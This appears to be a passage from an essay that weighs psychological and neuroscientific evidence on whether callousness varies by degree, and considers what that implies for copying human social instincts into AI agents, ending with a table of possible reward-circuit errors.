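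The groups can still help predict violence or guide treatment without being natural classes, just as shirt sizes are useful although bodies do not come in three kinds. Explosive men in the Illinois jail had more violent charges than the manipulative or antisocial-lifestyle men, which could matter to someone planning security or treatment. In a 2015 study by Mark Olver and colleagues, the secondary group began with a higher risk of violence than the primary group, and treatment brought the two to a similar level. Lilienfeld and colleagues think the primary and secondary clusters are almost certainly "densifications", regions where certain combinations of traits are more common, rather than taxa.

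### The meaning of a spectrum of callousness

People vary in callousness, from those who are easily moved by others' feelings to those who are hardly moved at all. Callousness is only one of several traits in psychopathy, so a single scale from ordinary people to psychopaths leaves out most of what distinguishes one psychopath from another. Premise 1 is therefore a set of claims, one for each trait, and evidence that impulsivity varies by degree does not show that concern for others does too.

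A change in someone's motives therefore has a direction as well as a size. An ordinary man who becomes one standard deviation more disinhibited will break more promises, and may regret it. If he instead becomes one standard deviation meaner, he may keep every promise that benefits him and stop caring about the people he made them to. Either change would make him "somewhat more psychopathic", but only the second would remove much of his concern for others. Similarly, an engineer who knew only that an artificial agent's motives differed slightly from a person's would not know whether to expect the agent to be reckless, bold or less concerned about people.

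## What a continuum of traits shows about causes

Premise 2 is that psychopathic traits vary among people because prosocial motives vary in strength. If concern for others were a single drive that varied by small degrees from person to person, callousness scores would form a continuum. But many other mechanisms would also produce a continuum, so the taxometric studies can't establish the premise.

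Researchers often infer the kind of cause from the distribution of scores. Kliem and colleagues say that a continuum suggests many risk factors that add up or interact, while a taxon suggests either one specific cause or a fork in development. But this inference can fail in both directions. A fork in development may turn children who at first differ only by degree into two types, and causes that are each either present or absent can add up to a continuum.

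### Four readings of the dimensional result

Guay and colleagues offered four interpretations of the continuum they found among prisoners. The simplest is that psychopathy really is a matter of degree, an extreme combination of traits and brain processes that vary in everyone. To support this, they cite research in which psychopathic traits predicted sexual coercion about equally well among criminals and non-criminals, and among adolescents and adults. This suggests that the effect is gradual, although a sample of non-criminals may include few people with very high scores.

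The checklist may also be too far removed from biology to reveal a type. Its items mostly describe how a person treats others, and years of upbringing and experience separate an abnormality in the brain from a rating for remorse. The variation they add could hide a sharp break in the underlying biology. Guay and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis with laboratory measures, such as how much a threatening picture strengthens a person's startle. This explanation is hard to rule out, because anyone who believes in a type can always blame the latest measure for not finding it. It would be more convincing if a measure closer to biology revealed a type, but the brain scans that Walters and colleagues analysed in 2014 did not.

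Mixing subtypes together could also hide a type. Suppose primary psychopaths are a natural class of people who feel little concern and little anxiety, while secondary psychopaths reach similar scores for many reasons and vary by degree. The PCL-R does not measure anxiety, so the secondary group would fill the gap between the class and other prisoners, and the curves would look dimensional. Guay and colleagues proposed using an anxiety questionnaire to remove the anxious high scorers, then repeating the analysis on everyone else. Researchers could also repeat it with the calm high scorers removed instead.

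The last interpretation is that several brain systems interact to produce each trait. Guay and colleagues cite a 2001 model in which impulsivity depends on at least four systems: the pursuit of reward, fear, aggression and a general weakness of restraint. Even if one of these systems were either normal or defective, with nothing in between, variation in the others could make impulsivity look continuous. Without a taxon to suggest a specific cause, researchers may have to follow people for years and track several processes at once.

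### Discrete causes beneath a smooth curve

Guay and colleagues support this last interpretation with a point that the behavioural geneticist Irving Gottesman made about intelligence in 1997. Intelligence scores form a continuum, but genes come in distinct versions, and a person has zero, one or two copies of each. When many genes each raise or lower the score slightly, and upbringing and schooling also affect it, the scores form a smooth curve. The curve therefore can't show whether its causes are continuous.

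This effect doesn't require many causes. Suppose that concern for others depends on ten parts of the brain's motivational system. Each part either works or fails completely, and fails in 30% of people, independently of the others. People then have 3 faults on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 1.45.

| Number of faults | Share of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 12.1% |
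| 2 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 3.7% |
| 7 or more | 1.1% |

The counts form a single hump with a tail on the right. They are whole numbers, but measurement error would hide the gaps between them. If each fault added 5 points to a PCL-R total, a rating error of about 3 points would merge the separate counts into one smooth curve with a standard deviation of about 7.8, close to the 7.9 that Guay and colleagues observed.

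A taxometric analysis of these scores would correctly favour a continuum, because no single split divides people into two classes. People with a given fault average only one more fault in total than people without it, a difference of about .7 standard deviations. This is well below the 1.25 that Ruscio and Wang recommend for each indicator.

Premise 2 would still be misleading, because nobody in the example has a slightly weak version of any part. A person with three faults has lost three of the ten parts entirely and kept the other seven, and there are 120 possible combinations of three. If one of the ten parts makes another person's pain unpleasant to watch, three people in ten would lack that part entirely, and the distribution of total scores would not show this.

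The taxometric results do limit how large such hidden faults could be. If one common fault strongly affected remorse, empathy and depth of emotion together, it should have appeared when Guay and colleagues analysed the affective facet separately, but the results were clearly dimensional. Any all-or-none faults behind callousness must therefore be rare or have modest effects on each trait.

### A type too rare to detect

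If 1% of offenders belonged to a distinct class, the 876 men in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath* would include about nine members of that class. Those nine could differ greatly from the others and still barely affect the results.

The MAMBAC peak for this class would lie at the cut nine men from the top. With the settings Guay and colleagues used, the last cut leaves at least 25 men above it, so the procedure never reaches the peak. MAXEIG does little better. With fifty windows and 90% overlap, each window would contain about 148 men, so the nine would make up at most 6% of the top window. If they differed from the other men by 2 standard deviations on each indicator, the mixture would add about .23 to the covariance in that window, compared with 1.0 in an evenly divided one. Skewed scores on a continuum can easily produce a rise of that size.

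A larger sample is only a limited help, because a rare class remains a small share of it. In the study by Guay and colleagues, 1% of the sample would be about 49 men, which is nearly enough in number but far below the recommended tenth of the sample. The taxometric results are therefore strong evidence against a class that includes one prisoner in five, but very weak evidence against one that includes one in a hundred. They do not support the rarer class either, and the case for it would need other evidence, such as a cause found only in the most callous people.

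### Twin studies of very callous children

Twin studies are one way to look for such a cause. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that differ among people. If identical twins are more alike in callousness than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute to it. *Heritability* is the proportion of the differences among people in a trait that comes from genetic differences. In *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) estimated the heritability of callous-unemotional traits at .59 in 13,486 British 7-year-olds and .51 in 1,196 American children aged 6 to 11.

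These figures cover the whole range of scores. To study the top end, researchers use DeFries-Fulker extremes analysis, which measures how far the twins of very high-scoring children fall back toward the average. In *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*, very callous identical twins scored 1.96 standard deviations above the average and their co-twins 1.42, or 72% as far. Very callous fraternal twins scored 2.02 standard deviations above the average and their co-twins only 0.71, or 35% as far. Doubling the difference between the two percentages gives a *group heritability* of about 0.75, which means that genetic differences account for about three quarters of the gap between very callous children and the average child.

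The psychologist Essi Viding and three colleagues had used the same method in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins, and the analysis focused on 612 children who scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above the average for callous-unemotional traits. A table in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the group heritability as .67, with a 95% confidence interval of .47 to .87.

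Comparing the two kinds of heritability is useful because different causes of extreme callousness would produce different results. If it came mainly from accidents that injured only one twin, the co-twins would be close to average and the group heritability would be near 0. If it always came from a single rare dominant gene, all the identical co-twins and about half of the fraternal ones would carry the gene, so the group heritability would be 2 × (1 − .5), or 1.0. If very callous children simply had more of the influences that affect everyone, the group heritability should be close to the heritability for the whole range.

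The heritability estimates of .67 and .75 for very callous children are somewhat higher than the whole-range estimates of .51 and .59. But the intervals around them are wide, and teachers made the ratings in the 2005 study, while parents made those that Tomlinson and colleagues analysed. The results fit the idea that callousness has the same causes in very callous children as in everyone else, but they don't prove it, because different sets of genes could produce similar heritabilities.

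These results also do not rule out a rare type. The children in these analyses were roughly the most callous tenth of ordinary schoolchildren, so a type that included 1% of all children would make up only about a tenth of them. Suppose a single dominant gene caused the callousness of the children of that type, while the rest had a group heritability of .6. The overall group heritability would be about .64, which samples of this size could not distinguish from .6.

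A stronger test is to repeat the analysis with increasingly strict cutoffs. *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor* did this for a broad measure of mental health problems in Swedish twins. Group heritability stayed between .42 and .45 at every cutoff, close to the .41 for the whole range. If most of the highest scorers belonged to a rare type with its own cause, the estimate would probably have shifted as the cutoff rose. A similar series of analyses for callousness would be more informative than one analysis of the top tenth.

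Children with the same score may also have become callous for different reasons. Tomlinson and colleagues found that differences in callousness depended more on influences that twins do not share when children were more anxious. In the larger sample, genetic influences also weakened as anxiety increased. The researchers suggest that some anxious children become callous in response to adversity, and that their callousness resembles the inherited kind but has a different origin. However, the twin data don't identify the adversity, and the estimate of influences that twins do not share includes measurement error. This is a particular concern in the British sample, where answers to the seven questions about callousness did not agree closely.

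Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 pairs of British twins from age 7 to 16. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the children's starting level of callousness, but only 43.6% of the variation in how it later changed. Of two teenagers with the same score, one may have shown little concern since early childhood and the other may have become colder over time, yet Premise 2 would require the same weak motive in both.

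### The search for genes

Direct studies of DNA have given less consistent results. In *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, Viding, Price and colleagues (2013) compared identical and fraternal twins in a British sample and confirmed that callous-unemotional behaviour was highly heritable. They then took one child from each pair, 2,930 in all, and tested whether unrelated children with slightly more similar DNA were also more similar in callousness. This second method gave a heritability estimate near zero for callousness but substantial estimates for cognitive traits in the same sample.

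The DNA method includes only common genetic variants whose effects add together. It misses most rare variants and combinations of genes that matter only when they occur together, both of which would make identical twins more alike. Alternatively, twin studies may overestimate heritability. If rare variants with large effects explain the gap between the two methods' estimates, some very callous children might have a cause that most other children lack. The 2013 results don't show which explanation is right.

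Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues (2026), in *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults*, studied up to 10,558 adults who had rated their own psychopathic traits. Common variants explained 12% to 14% of the variation, but no single variant had a statistically significant effect. Researchers would expect this if very many variants each had a tiny effect. *The next 10 years of behavioural genomic research* calls this pattern "extreme polygenicity" and describes it as typical of behavioural traits. It is Gottesman's point on a much larger scale. The results make a common gene with a large effect unlikely, but they provide little evidence about rare variants or a rare class of people.

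*Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* reported one significant variant among 3,217 people with alcohol dependence. The result only just passed the usual threshold, so it needs replication. The variant may also have little to do with callousness. Tubbs and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of .54 between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour, so the genetic influences on the two overlap only partly.

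Even a complete list of the genes would not settle whether Premise 2 is true. Each variant is either present or absent, but thousands of small effects could adjust a brain circuit so finely that the motive itself varied by degree. The genetic evidence so far fits this possibility better than it fits the example of ten complete failures. But it does not identify the circuit, or show that the genes affect callousness by weakening concern for others rather than, say, by reducing fear of punishment.

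### Loss of concern after injury or disease

How a trait varies among people is a separate question from how damage affects it in one person. Eyesight ranges continuously from good to poor, but a surgeon could not infer from this whether cutting an optic nerve would blur a patient's sight or end it. Similarly, the spread of callousness across a population cannot show what happens when some of the mechanisms behind one person's concern for others fail. Such damage is arguably a closer parallel to errors in an artificial copy than ordinary differences among people are.

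In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues studied 25 patients with damage to this area, which lies low in the front of the brain near the midline. They compared them with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere and 40 people with no brain damage. Participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handgrip to earn two to ten. The credits went to the participant in half of the trials and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. The patients with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as the other groups, but about a quarter less for the stranger.

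On average, then, the damage reduced the patients' willingness to help but did not eliminate it. But some patients may have lost most of their concern and others none. The damage also affected more than concern for others. When the required effort was lowest, these patients chose to work 81% of the time, compared with 92% for people without brain damage.

The location of the damage affected the direction of the change as well as its size. Damage nearer the midline went with less prosocial behaviour, and damage farther to the side went with more, compared with patients whose injuries were elsewhere. The amount of damage alone would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The researchers compared patients with and without damage at each point in the brain, which shows where damage matters but not whether twice as much damage causes twice the loss of concern.

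Frontotemporal dementia destroys brain tissue gradually, so it gives better evidence about the extent of damage. In the behavioural variant, social behaviour and empathy deteriorate as the disease progresses. Carr and Mendez (2018), in *Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, combined ten studies and found that patients scored about one standard deviation below healthy people on emotional empathy. General mental decline does not seem to fully explain the loss. *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* tested 37 patients in the early or mild stages, and difficulties with planning or recognising emotions did not explain their reduced concern for people who were harmed.

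The loss of concern appears to be greater when certain regions are more damaged. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders* reports that, among 24 patients, those with less concern had lost more tissue in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial area. *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy* also links reduced prosocial behaviour to tissue loss in the brain's reward network. However, neither result shows that concern declines in proportion to the damage. If concern held steady until half of a region was gone and then collapsed, patients with more damage would still have less concern on average.

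In the inherited forms of the disease, a yes-or-no cause has effects that depend on time. *Examining empathy deficits across familial forms of frontotemporal dementia* compared 460 carriers of a mutation in one of three genes with 216 non-carriers, using empathy ratings from a relative or someone else who knew them well. Carriers with full symptoms scored lower than both non-carriers and carriers at earlier stages. Among carriers with very mild symptoms, only those with a mutation in *C9orf72* scored significantly lower than non-carriers, and the difference was barely significant. Carriers have the mutation from conception, but clear loss of empathy comes with the illness, usually in middle age or later. Because the study compared different people at each stage, it can't show whether one person's empathy declines steadily or stays intact for years and then declines quickly.

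## How concern for others varies among people

Premise 2 is that people differ in psychopathic traits because their prosocial motives differ in strength. Ratings of callousness are only indirect evidence about those motives. Researchers can get more direct evidence by letting people spend money or effort on someone else, or by recording how their brains respond to another person's pain.

### What callousness ratings measure

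Suppose a man finds a colleague crying in the office kitchen. He may recognise that she is upset (*cognitive empathy*), begin to feel upset himself (*affective empathy*), want her to feel better (*empathic concern*), and miss his train to stay with her. Any of these can occur without the others. A swindler can recognise a victim's fear without sharing it, and someone who shares a colleague's distress may leave the room to escape it. Of the four, only empathic concern is a prosocial motive. Missing the train is good evidence of that motive but not proof, since he might be trying to impress her.

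Callousness ratings combine several traits, some of which aren't about concern for others. Questionnaires on callous-unemotional traits ask whether a child is helpful, considerate of other people's feelings and guilty after misbehaving, but also whether the child works hard. A lazy child can therefore score as more callous than a diligent one who cares no more about other people. *Applying a Network Approach To Characterize Gender Differences in Conduct Problems* found that lack of guilt was the item that most strongly connected callous-unemotional traits with conduct problems.

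In *The Chinese version of the cognitive, affective, and somatic empathy scale*, children's callous-unemotional scores correlated at −.32 with cognitive empathy, −.38 with affective empathy and −.23 with somatic empathy, meaning bodily reactions to what others feel. Children with higher scores tended to have less of all three kinds of empathy, but even the correlation with affective empathy accounts for only about 14% of the differences in their callous-unemotional scores. Milone, Cerniglia and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy in Youths with Conduct Disorder and Callous-Unemotional Traits*, studied 60 Italian boys with conduct disorder and also found that the more callous boys had less cognitive and emotional empathy, unlike the popular picture of a psychopath who reads other people's feelings perfectly but shares none of them.

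The American Psychiatric Association turned these traits into a category in DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual. A clinician can add the specifier "with limited prosocial emotions" to a child's diagnosis of conduct disorder if the child shows at least two of four features across different relationships and situations. The features are lack of remorse or guilt, callous lack of empathy, lack of concern about performance, and shallow emotion.

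Kliem and colleagues applied a version of this rule to their German ninth graders. They used one question for each feature and counted the feature as present only if the student scored 3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Of the students, 8.1% met the threshold. A student with scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 would qualify with a total of 6, while a student with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2 would not, despite a total of 9. The trait looked continuous in the same survey, so the specifier is a cutoff on a scale.

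The cutoff may still be useful, because young people with more of these traits tend to respond less well to treatment. But the specifier's name is misleading. A boy who doesn't care about schoolwork and shows little emotion has two of the four features, even if he feels guilty when he hurts someone and readily comforts his friends.

### What people give up for others

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money with a stranger who has no say. Sharing only costs the player money, so the game is a fairly direct measure of unselfishness. Other games are harder to interpret, such as the ultimatum game, where the stranger can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. A selfish player may therefore make a fair offer to avoid rejection.

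Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in six economic games and found average correlations between −.18 and .26. Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), in *Toward a (more) parsimonious account of the link between ‘dark’ personality*, point out that the correlations for psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism were only −.11 to −.18. Even a correlation of −.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in players' behaviour. The true correlations may be weaker, because publication bias was worse for these four traits than for any of the others.

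*Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a meta-analysis limited to psychopathy, also found that people with more psychopathic traits cooperated less, although the effect on their winnings depended on the game. Another meta-analysis, *Situational Affordances and Psychopathy*, found that the link between psychopathy and exploitation differed between single and repeated games. Repeated games are hard to use as a measure of concern because a selfish player has good reason to cooperate with someone he will meet again.

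Hilbig and Thielmann then ran ten new studies with eight games, aiming for 1,000 people in each. They measured the four dark traits and a broader trait called D, the tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others, and to hold beliefs that justify doing so. An increase of one standard deviation in a single dark trait multiplied the odds of a prosocial choice by .63 on average, and the same increase in D multiplied them by .46. If 70% of people with average scores made the prosocial choice, these figures imply that about 60% of people one standard deviation higher on a dark trait would, and about 52% of people one standard deviation higher on D.

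In 36 of 40 tests, the separate traits no longer predicted selfish choices once the researchers controlled for D. Psychopathy therefore seems to predict selfishness in these games through the disregard for others that it shares with the other dark traits, not through boldness or impulsiveness. This fits Premise 2 fairly well, but D also includes spite and self-justifying beliefs, so a high score can reflect more than weak concern.

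These studies can't show whether generosity declines steadily or drops suddenly near the top of the scale, because the researchers fitted logistic curves, which are always smooth. The players were visitors to a website about dark traits, and they made decisions about imaginary money. In one version of the dictator game they could choose among many amounts, yet 87% either changed nothing or gave exactly enough to make the shares equal, which could happen even if the motive behind their choices varied smoothly.

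In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants could click boxes on a screen to earn real money for themselves or for a stranger. They were less willing to work for the stranger, and the gap widened as the work became harder. Most people, then, value a stranger's reward less than their own, and a callous person may simply have a stronger version of this bias.

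*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* tested about 40 dementia patients on how strongly they avoided harming another person. Patients with higher callous-unemotional ratings were less averse to it (*p* = .004), while ratings of antisocial traits showed no relationship with harm aversion (*p* = .98). However, the more callous patients were also less averse to harming themselves (*p* = .04), so some of them may have been indifferent to harm in general.

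Hypothetical dilemmas give stranger results. In *Rational, emotional, or both*, people with higher scores on the affective facet tended to refuse to break a moral rule for the sake of a better outcome, while those with higher interpersonal or antisocial scores tended to accept breaking it. Both patterns appeared only when the dilemmas came with emotional feedback. People can refuse for reasons other than concern for the victim, so their answers are a poor substitute for choices in which they have to give something up.

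Some callous people may also enjoy treating others badly, which the triarchic trait of meanness allows for. In *Inverted Social Reward*, people with high levels of psychopathic traits reported that they liked antisocial behaviour and disliked prosocial behaviour. But the two studies behind this claim looked for associations, which can arise even if callous people only enjoy helping less than others do. If their preferences really are reversed, Premise 2 is incomplete, because some of the variation among people comes from a hostile motive rather than a weak prosocial one.

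In the same work, people with high interpersonal psychopathic traits were especially motivated by admiration compared with money. This fits poorly with Byrnes's suggestion that both Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward are very weak in sociopaths. A charming manipulator may want people to think well of him without caring how they feel.

### Kidney donors and the idea of a single continuum

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, studies people at the other extreme, such as those who give a kidney to a stranger. In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), she and her colleagues compared 19 donors with 20 people who had never donated an organ. The participants looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces while a scanner recorded their brain activity. According to Georgetown University's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*,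 the right amygdala was larger on average in the donors and responded more strongly to fearful faces. The donors were also better at recognising fear.

Earlier studies had found smaller amygdalas and weaker responses to fear in psychopaths. Marsh and her colleagues therefore proposed a "caring continuum" with extraordinary altruists at one end. But they scanned only donors and controls, so the comparison with psychopaths depends on other researchers' samples and methods. The groups were also small, with about 20 people in each. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, and its estimates are imprecise.

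The two extremes do not seem to be exact opposites either. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review, describes psychopaths as responding weakly to every emotional expression, whereas the donors responded more strongly than controls to fear but less strongly to anger. A meta-analysis cited in *Callous-Unemotional Traits in Adolescents' Daily Life* found that people with callous-unemotional traits processed fear differently, but not anger, disgust or happiness. If the meta-analysis is right, altruists and callous people may lie on a single scale of sensitivity to fear, while their responses to anger vary separately.

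Evidence about people at the callous end of the range is mixed. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* found no significant relation between psychopathy and the amygdala's response to scenes of people harming others. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, violent scenes produced stronger responses in psychopathic offenders than in controls, including in the insula, a region involved in emotion and bodily feeling. The researchers found comparable effects in members of the public with more psychopathic traits. This similarity supports a continuum between ordinary people and offenders, but it does not suggest that the brain's response simply weakens as psychopathy increases.

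A later study from Marsh's group included many more people and measured behaviour as well as using questionnaires. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, compared 207 controls with 347 altruists. The altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, other organ donors, bone marrow donors, humanitarian aid workers and people awarded medals for heroic rescues.

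Of these participants, 217 altruists and 58 controls completed a *social discounting* task. They imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a spouse or best friend at number 1 to a near-stranger at number 100. They then chose whether to keep various sums or give them up for the person at a given place on the list. The amount people will give up usually follows this formula:

*v* = *V*₀ ÷ (1 + *kN*)

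Here *N* is the person's place on the list, *V*₀ is the undiscounted value of the money, and *k* is the rate at which generosity falls with distance. The estimated logarithm of *k* was 1.33 lower in people who had donated a kidney to a stranger than in controls (95% confidence interval .43 to 2.24), which makes the donors' *k* about a quarter as large if the logarithm is natural. The table shows this difference for two imaginary people who both start from $80.

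| Place on the list | Given up by someone with *k* = .05 | Given up by someone with *k* = .013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $76 | $79 |
| 10 | $53 | $71 |
| 100 | $13 | $35 |

The two people give up almost the same amount for those closest to them, but one gives up more than twice as much as the other for a near-stranger. People can therefore differ in how far their concern for others extends as well as in how strong it is. A man who adores his children and robs old people may have a normal *V*₀ and a very high *k*, which a single callousness score would not show.

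The altruists also scored higher on honesty-humility, which reflects unwillingness to gain at others' expense, and lower on personal distress, the tendency to become upset for oneself in an emergency. They did not report more empathy than controls. The five best predictors of altruism that a program selected from 25 variables were discounting, honesty-humility, personal distress and two others. The program did not select the participants' scores on a psychopathy questionnaire. With the five variables, it had a 76% chance of ranking a randomly chosen altruist above a randomly chosen control.

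Rhoads and colleagues nevertheless saw support for a caring continuum, because selfish and exploitative people tend to have the opposite traits. The results for discounting and honesty-humility fit that view. The psychopathy scores are less of a problem for it than they may seem, since most controls probably have low scores too and honesty-humility measures some of the same traits. But if extraordinary altruists do not report unusual empathy, extending a callousness questionnaire to measure lower levels of callousness would not necessarily identify them.

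In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 controls. The donors expressed more concern about harm and more support for helping everyone impartially, a pattern the researchers described as broadly opposite to psychopathy. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the two groups did not differ in their basic values.

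Heroism is the clearest problem for the idea that antisocial and altruistic behaviour are opposite ends of one continuum. *Psychopathy and Pride* found, as several earlier studies had, that people who reported more heroic acts also tended to report more antisocial ones. A fearless person may be quicker both to enter a burning building and to start a fight, whereas people usually deliberate for a long time before donating a kidney. Because boldness affects both heroism and crime, the same person can be prone to both even if concern for others lies on a single continuum.

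The donor studies also can't rule out a gap between groups, because average scores for psychopaths, ordinary people and donors could fall in the expected order even if each group were a separate type. A better test would give all three groups the same tasks and include enough people who fall between them to show whether scores change gradually.

### Asking offenders to empathise

Callous people might be unable to share others' feelings, or they might share them only when something prompts them to. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues at the University of Groningen tested these possibilities with 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls. The participants watched videos of hands interacting in emotional ways and experienced similar interactions themselves, so the researchers could see whether watching engaged the brain regions involved in the experience.

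When the participants simply watched the videos, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the controls. The difference became much smaller when the researchers then told everyone to empathize with the people in the videos. Christian Keysers, who supervised the work with Valeria Gazzola, told the BBC that psychopaths have "a switch to turn it on and off" and that the switch seems to be off by default, according to The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*.

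In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, Keysers and Gazzola distinguish being able to empathise from tending to do so. They suggest that the tendency may better predict whether people will make sacrifices to help others. This is plausible, since outside experiments people are rarely told to empathise with someone in trouble. On this reading, the offenders' ability to empathise was largely intact, but their tendency to do so was weak.

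However, the offenders' brain activity may have increased because they were imagining the touch or pain, or concentrating harder, without caring about anyone in the videos. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural. With only 18 offenders, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups after the instruction. The pattern may not be specific to psychopathy, because Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence of a similar effect in autism.

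Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, addressed the worry about effort. They showed unpleasant pictures to 67 people on probation or parole and asked them to watch normally, increase their emotional response or decrease it. The 15 people with PCL-R scores of 30 or more had weaker brain responses when they watched normally, but not when they tried to increase their emotions. Effort alone is unlikely to explain this result, because increasing and decreasing an emotion both take effort, yet emotion-related regions responded more when participants tried to increase it. However, the pictures included snakes and spiders as well as people crying, so the study shows that callous people can intensify their own emotions, not that they can make themselves care about others.

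These results don't settle whether the response weakens gradually or drops only at high PCL-R scores. People with low and middling scores did not differ when they watched normally, while those with high scores responded less, which looks like a sudden drop. Yet in the left insula, the response fell as the total score rose across the whole sample. That correlation could come mostly from the high scorers, and a group of 15 is too small to distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one.

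Jean Decety and colleagues obtained a less hopeful result in 2013 when they scanned 121 prison inmates. The inmates saw pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined the accident happening to themselves or to someone else, according to Medical News Today. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports that imagining their own pain engaged empathy-related regions in the psychopathic inmates, but imagining another person's pain did not. Activity instead rose in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. The result may differ from Meffert's because being told to imagine someone else in pain is not quite the same as being told to feel with them. Still, being told to think about another person is not always enough to engage empathy-related regions.

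Even if the offenders' ability to share feelings is intact, the cause of their weak tendency to do so might still be all-or-none. The trigger could be missing entirely, so that they share feelings only when instructed to. A weak trigger, which Premise 2 requires, would produce much the same group averages. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure spontaneous responses in many people across the full range of callousness. They would also need to see what people do after the instruction, because Meffert's experiment did not test whether offenders who felt more for the person in the video would give up anything to help.

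## How a copy of human social instincts could go wrong

Premise 3 is that errors in an artificial copy of human social instincts would resemble the differences among people. To test this, we need some idea of what could go wrong in such a copy, which depends on how the instincts work. Nobody knows how they work in detail, but Byrnes has proposed an account specific enough to show where a copy might fail.

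### From another person's feeling to a reward

Byrnes set out the account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He starts with a puzzle, the *symbol grounding problem*. Suppose Jun tells Maria that Xiu admires her. A pattern of activity in Maria's cortex represents this news, but she learned about Jun and Xiu during her lifetime, so her genes could not have specified the pattern. Yet the news pleases her at once, so the innate part of her brain, which contains no information about Xiu, must somehow receive a signal that someone has warm feelings about her. Programmers would face the same problem, because they could not write a reward for Xiu's happiness without knowing which of the agent's learned patterns represents it.

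Byrnes suggests that the brain solves the problem in four steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that another person is present. Through learning, the signal also comes on when Maria merely thinks about someone.
2. Maria's brain learns which patterns in the cortex accompany her own feelings, such as pain.
3. When the signal for another person comes on, her brain briefly stops attending to her own body. If a pattern for pain is active at that moment, it probably represents the other person's pain.
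4. The innate part of the brain turns this reading into a reward or a punishment. The result depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and on how much the encounter seems to matter.

With some simplification, the last step is a multiplication:

Reward = *C* × *F* × *A* × *P*

*C* is 1 when Maria is thinking about a person and 0 otherwise. *F* runs from +1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy. *A* is her physiological arousal, which reflects how important the encounter feels. *P* is the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) that the other person seems to feel. If Maria's friend Zoe is in pain, with *P* at −4 and *A* at .5, the product is 1 × 1 × .5 × −4, or −2. Maria finds Zoe's pain unpleasant, so she wants it to stop.

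The same circuit can make Maria want approval. When Zoe looks her in the eye, Zoe is thinking about Maria just when Maria's circuit is most sensitive to Zoe's feelings. Maria therefore learns to want Zoe to feel good about her in particular (Approval Reward), as well as to feel good in general (Sympathy Reward). With an enemy, *F* is negative, and the same two situations produce enjoyment of the enemy's suffering (Schadenfreude Reward) and an urge to pick fights (Provocation Reward). Byrnes would leave these last two out of an artificial agent, most simply by keeping *F* always positive.

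He calls the account a sketch, including in the subtitle of a preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He is confident about the innate detectors and the learning that extends them, less confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative. Nobody has found the neurons that would carry the signal for another person or the signal for friend or enemy. The formula is therefore a guess about the brain, but still useful as a list of places where a copy could go wrong.

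In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers how programmers might build such a circuit. He leans toward showing the agent many videos of people, then searching its learned concepts for ones that match human emotions and labelling them. Ordinary face and speech recognition software could serve as the innate detectors. He warns against slavishly copying human drives, since the same drives might produce different behaviour in an agent without a human body or culture.

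The table shows how five kinds of error would change an artificial agent's response to Zoe's pain, assuming a correct copy would give −2, as it does for Maria.

| Error | Change | Reward when Zoe is in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Drive too weak | *A* falls from .5 to .1 | −.4 |
| Drive missing | The result is always 0 | 0 |
| Drive attached to the wrong beings | *C* is 0 for Zoe and 1 for a doll | 0 |
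| Reversed sign | *F* is −1 | +2 |
| Sound drive in an unusual agent | None | −2 |

### A weak or missing drive

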